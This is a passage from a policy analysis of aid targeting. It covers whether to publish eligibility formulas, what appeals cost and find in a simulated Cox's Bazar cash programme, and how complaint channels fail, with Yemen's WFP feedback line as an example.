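The other objection is that publishing the criteria would help people game them. Some people probably would, as in Indonesia and Colombia, but a family can't correct an error in its data if it doesn't know which traits the formula uses. A reasonable compromise is to publish the traits, withhold their exact weights, and let an independent auditor inspect the whole formula. Jordan's Takaful formula is more secret than it needs to be to prevent fraud.

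### What appeals cost and what they find

The appeal step needs the most money and staff. The simulated programme in Cox's Bazar rejected 79,000 households, of which 14,220 were poor in the earlier survey example. If 62% of the poor households and 50% of the others appealed, the two rates seen in Lebanon, the agency would receive about 41,200 appeals, including about 8,800 from poor households.

About 21% of the appeals would then come from poor families, barely more than the 18% among all rejected households. Whether a family appeals is therefore a poor guide to need, so staff have to collect new evidence. At $1.25 for a 15-minute visit, reviewing every case would cost about $52,000, or 1% of the $5 million budget. The visits would take 100 interviewers about 13 working days, not counting travel. The real number of appeals could be much lower, because the Lebanese families were losing aid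 they already had.

Paying the families who win their appeals costs far more than reviewing their cases. If the agency held back 10% of its 21,000 payments, it could help 2,100 families on appeal, fewer than a quarter of the poor families who appealed. That would leave 2,100 fewer payments for the first round. Holding money back is worthwhile only if the review identifies poor families more accurately than the original method did. That is likely if staff use a scorecard to correct phone scores, but doubtful if they run the same formula again.

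People also have to know that they can complain. It is hard for them to dispute a choice if they don't know how the programme made it, and in Cox's Bazar people often did not. A hotline can repeat the original exclusion, because a family with no phone is missing from both the scores and the complaints. Interviewers in the yearly survey should therefore ask rejected households whether they know how to appeal, whether they tried and whether anyone replied. An agency can also file 20 test complaints and time the answers. If reviewers uphold almost none of the real complaints, the agency should have someone else re-examine a sample.

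A complaints system can also stop working when people need it most. A WFP report on Yemen describes the agency's feedback line as "non-functional" because of constraints in the Houthi-controlled areas. At the same time, WFP was re-registering people and reconsidering who should get its limited aid. Its staff and partners still made 1,523 monitoring visits in government-held areas in one month, and 1,372 calls to check deliveries and collect data on hunger. These can reveal missing food, but a family that has dropped off the list may never get a visit or a call. While its line is down, an agency should station staff at distribution points to take appeals in person and, where it can, put off removing individual families from the list.
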